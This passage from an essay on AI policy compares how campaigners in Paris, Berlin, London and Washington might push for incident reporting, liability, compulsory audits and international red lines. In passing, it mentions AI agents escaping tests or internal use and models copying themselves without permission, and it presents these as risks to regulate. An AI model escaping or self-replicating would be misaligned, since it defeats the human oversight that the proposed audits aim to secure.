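Incident reporting is the policy that best unites people worried about current harms with people worried about catastrophic risk. A law could require companies to report both a chatbot that encouraged suicide and an agent that escaped from a test, and regulators could learn from near misses before anyone died.

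Liability works well for harms with a victim who can sue, but badly for the worst catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets. Liability might still lead insurers to demand safer practices.

Audits can address both discrimination and catastrophic risk, but only if the law requires auditors to check for both. An auditor checking a recruitment program would ask whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but would have no reason to ask whether the underlying model can copy itself to another computer.

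### Sovereignty as a French argument

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a press release from the European AI Forum, the order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The forum's president, Daniel Abbou, said that those who do not control AI "will be controlled by it" and demanded a summit on European technology. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that a few days later, at the G7 summit in France, Ursula von der Leyen told American leaders and executives that sharing the best models was in everyone's interest.

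The order gave French safety campaigners an opening by making dependence on American companies a concrete problem. They can argue that a sovereign country needs its own experts to test foreign models before its hospitals and power stations use them. A minister who distrusts Anthropic's warnings has the same reason to distrust its safety assurances. On this view, Inésia, the French AI institute, would support French sovereignty as much as Mistral does.

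The same order also helps people who want France to develop AI faster. They can argue that if Washington can cut off a French company's AI overnight, France needs its own model, and that tests delaying it would help the Americans. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that the episode strengthened the political case for European companies such as Mistral, but that full technological sovereignty is unachievable.

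Some safety organisations have tried to combine the two arguments. CeSIA helped write the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* with researchers from Oxford, Munich, Aachen and Montreal. *A Blueprint* proposes that middle-sized powers develop advanced AI together while they can still afford the training. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that employs one of Trippenbach's co-authors, also supported a Franco-German plan for a European frontier laboratory, arguing that it could produce more reliable models.

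A public laboratory might be more careful than a private one, but it would also add another competitor to the race, and its engineers would face pressure to justify its funding by catching up. Whether sovereignty helps safety depends largely on whether its supporters would apply the same tests to French models as to American ones. Arthur Mensch's advice to keep Mythos away from French army code promoted sovereignty without addressing safety, because he did not suggest that anyone test Mistral's models for the same abilities.

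### One audit law in four capitals

Campaigners could make the same proposal in Paris, Berlin, London and Washington, but they would need different arguments for it in each. For example, they might propose that the developer of any frontier model must let independent experts test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and must give the results to a public authority.

In Paris, campaigners for compulsory testing would argue that France should not have to take an American company's word for what its models can do. The CGT, a trade union confederation, might add that workers' representatives should see the test results too. Mistral has signed a declaration that supports outside testing, but it would probably resist compulsory tests that cost it as much as they cost OpenAI, and the finance ministry would probably side with Mistral. A likely compromise would exempt smaller European companies,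 so the law would not cover Mistral's models.

In Berlin, supporters of compulsory AI audits could point to the regular inspections that German cars must undergo at organisations such as TÜV, which also test lifts and boilers. The TIC Council, the trade body for testing and certification companies, signed the 2025 call for red lines on AI, and its members would earn money from compulsory audits. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has signed an appeal for testing before release. Opposition would come from industry associations that want Europe to catch up first, and perhaps from companies that build products on American models and fear losing access to them. The inspection companies could be awkward allies, because routine checks of ordinary business software would bring them more work than a few difficult tests of frontier models.

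The UK already has the experts, so the debate there is about whether to make a voluntary arrangement legally binding. Supporters could quote the head of MI6 and the Labour MP Liam Byrne. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, would repeat his warning about losing access to American models, and some people at the AI Security Institute might quietly agree with him.

In Washington, Republicans are more likely to respond to arguments about terrorism and Chinese spying, and Democrats to arguments about children and jobs. Trump voters' reactions to weapons of mass destruction in the message test offer some support for the claim about Republicans. Opponents would include industry-funded campaign groups such as Leading the Future and White House advisers who suspect the leading companies' motives. Some of those companies might support audits, which they can afford more easily than their rivals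 can. Safety campaigners might oppose a federal audit law that cancelled stricter state rules.

A coalition that wins this argument could still end up with a weakly drafted law. The timing of the audit matters most. A law written to protect consumers would naturally require an audit before a company puts a model on sale, but an AI agent could escape earlier, while the company was using it privately to write software. Who pays the auditor matters too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the highest ratings turned out to be worthless. The law also has to set a consequence for failing the audit, such as a ban on release. Unions, parents and inspection companies might accept a law without any of these provisions, so safety campaigners would have to insist on them.

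### Movements across borders

National movements gain credibility from one another. A French campaigner who can name Chinese, African and American supporters is harder to portray as an agent of Californian donors, and American campaigners benefit from the EU's laws, which already bind American companies. The movements' interests conflict over how much to demand. French groups can usefully demand that the EU enforce its AI Act, while Americans, who have no such federal law, have less to lose by demanding a ban.

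CeSIA and the AI governance non-profit The Future Society organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI should never do or be used for. They did not endorse particular limits, but their examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance, AI that generates images of child abuse, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The call puts the joint strategy into practice because these examples cover the concerns of both children's charities and researchers who study extinction risk.

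More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed. The organisers give no totals by country, but many signatories listed their jobs, which allows a comparison of who signed in each country. The table gives examples from that list and from Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. Its last column shows people named in the launch announcement of another appeal, described in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

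| Country | Red lines call | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| France | Jean Jouzel, climate scientist; Laurence Devillers, AI professor; Anne Alombert, philosopher | None named |
| Germany | Sergey Lagodinsky, Green member of the European Parliament; Katharina Morik, AI researcher | None named |
| United Kingdom | Beeban Kidron, children's rights campaigner; Tim Clement-Jones, peer | Stephen Fry, actor; Richard Branson, businessman |
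| United States | Joseph Stiglitz, economist; Scott Wiener, California senator; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | Steve Bannon, former Trump adviser; Susan Rice, former Obama adviser; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple |

The French signatories included Jouzel, a climate scientist; Brice Lalonde, a former environment minister; and Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders. CeSIA had therefore reached well beyond the people who already feared extinction, to critics of digital life such as Alombert. None of the leading signatories came from Mistral, although OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed.

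In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute deliberately gathered people who normally oppose one another, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, as well as evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. This mix mostly reflects American politics and would not help much in France, where Bannon's support might put off the left. According to Euronews (2025), Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, did not sign, although Suleyman had said that nobody should invent superintelligence before proving it safe.

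A poll released with the statement found that 64% of Americans wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement on safety. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. That goes beyond the poll, which found only that 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute now lists 134,015 signatures, without a breakdown by country.

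Neither appeal has achieved its aim. No country has banned superintelligence, and the British government has refused to. Governments have not agreed on red lines, and the deadline is less than a month away. In the six months after the launch, the red-lines organisers held six workshops in five countries, with officials and researchers from Europe, Asia and the Americas. They report that the same six dangers came up independently at each, including loss of control and children's safety. Because the organisers convened all six workshops, this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

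Their vocabulary has spread further than their demands. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk combined the call for limits with a complaint that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, an argument that would suit the French left. CeSIA and its partners have since made a more specific demand. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. This demand addresses catastrophe more directly than a general list of red lines, but a children's charity has less reason to sign it.

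### Governments and their institutes

Governments sign appeals that suit their position. Merz signed the September 2026 appeal for compulsory testing, but Stanciuc notes that the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Japan and India did not. In November, France and Britain signed the voluntary Paris Call, while Germany was absent from the published lists. One explanation is that Germany has no large language model company that compulsory tests would burden, while France has Mistral and Britain fears losing access to American models. Finland signed both, so governments do not have to choose between them.

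Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's director, welcomed the September calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). The countries most willing to act have few frontier developers of their own. Their power comes from their markets, and they weaken it when they ask Washington for access to the models they want to control.

Poorer countries also want access to computing power. Participants at a November summit in Barbados supported keeping frontier models under human control but asked for shared regional pools of AI chips as well. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Europeans who want these countries' votes will probably have to offer them computing power. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the UN secretary-general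 asked governments for a framework within a year, which could be almost a year after the red-lines deadline. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid global progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

National AI institutes can cooperate without a treaty. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, France, the European Commission and six other members formed an international network of institutes. Experts from several of the institutes tested a Meta model together to see how differences in method affected the results. Germany belonged only through the Commission. The red-lines organisers think the network could help verify an international agreement.

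If the institutes worked together, the French could see the British team's findings, and the British could spread tests across more languages and specialists. But American companies trust the British institute enough to give it early access to their models, and OpenAI might object if it passed details to a government that promotes Mistral. In June 2025 the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes could therefore agree on joint testing methods more easily than on sharing results, although shared results would do more to convince a sceptical minister in Paris.
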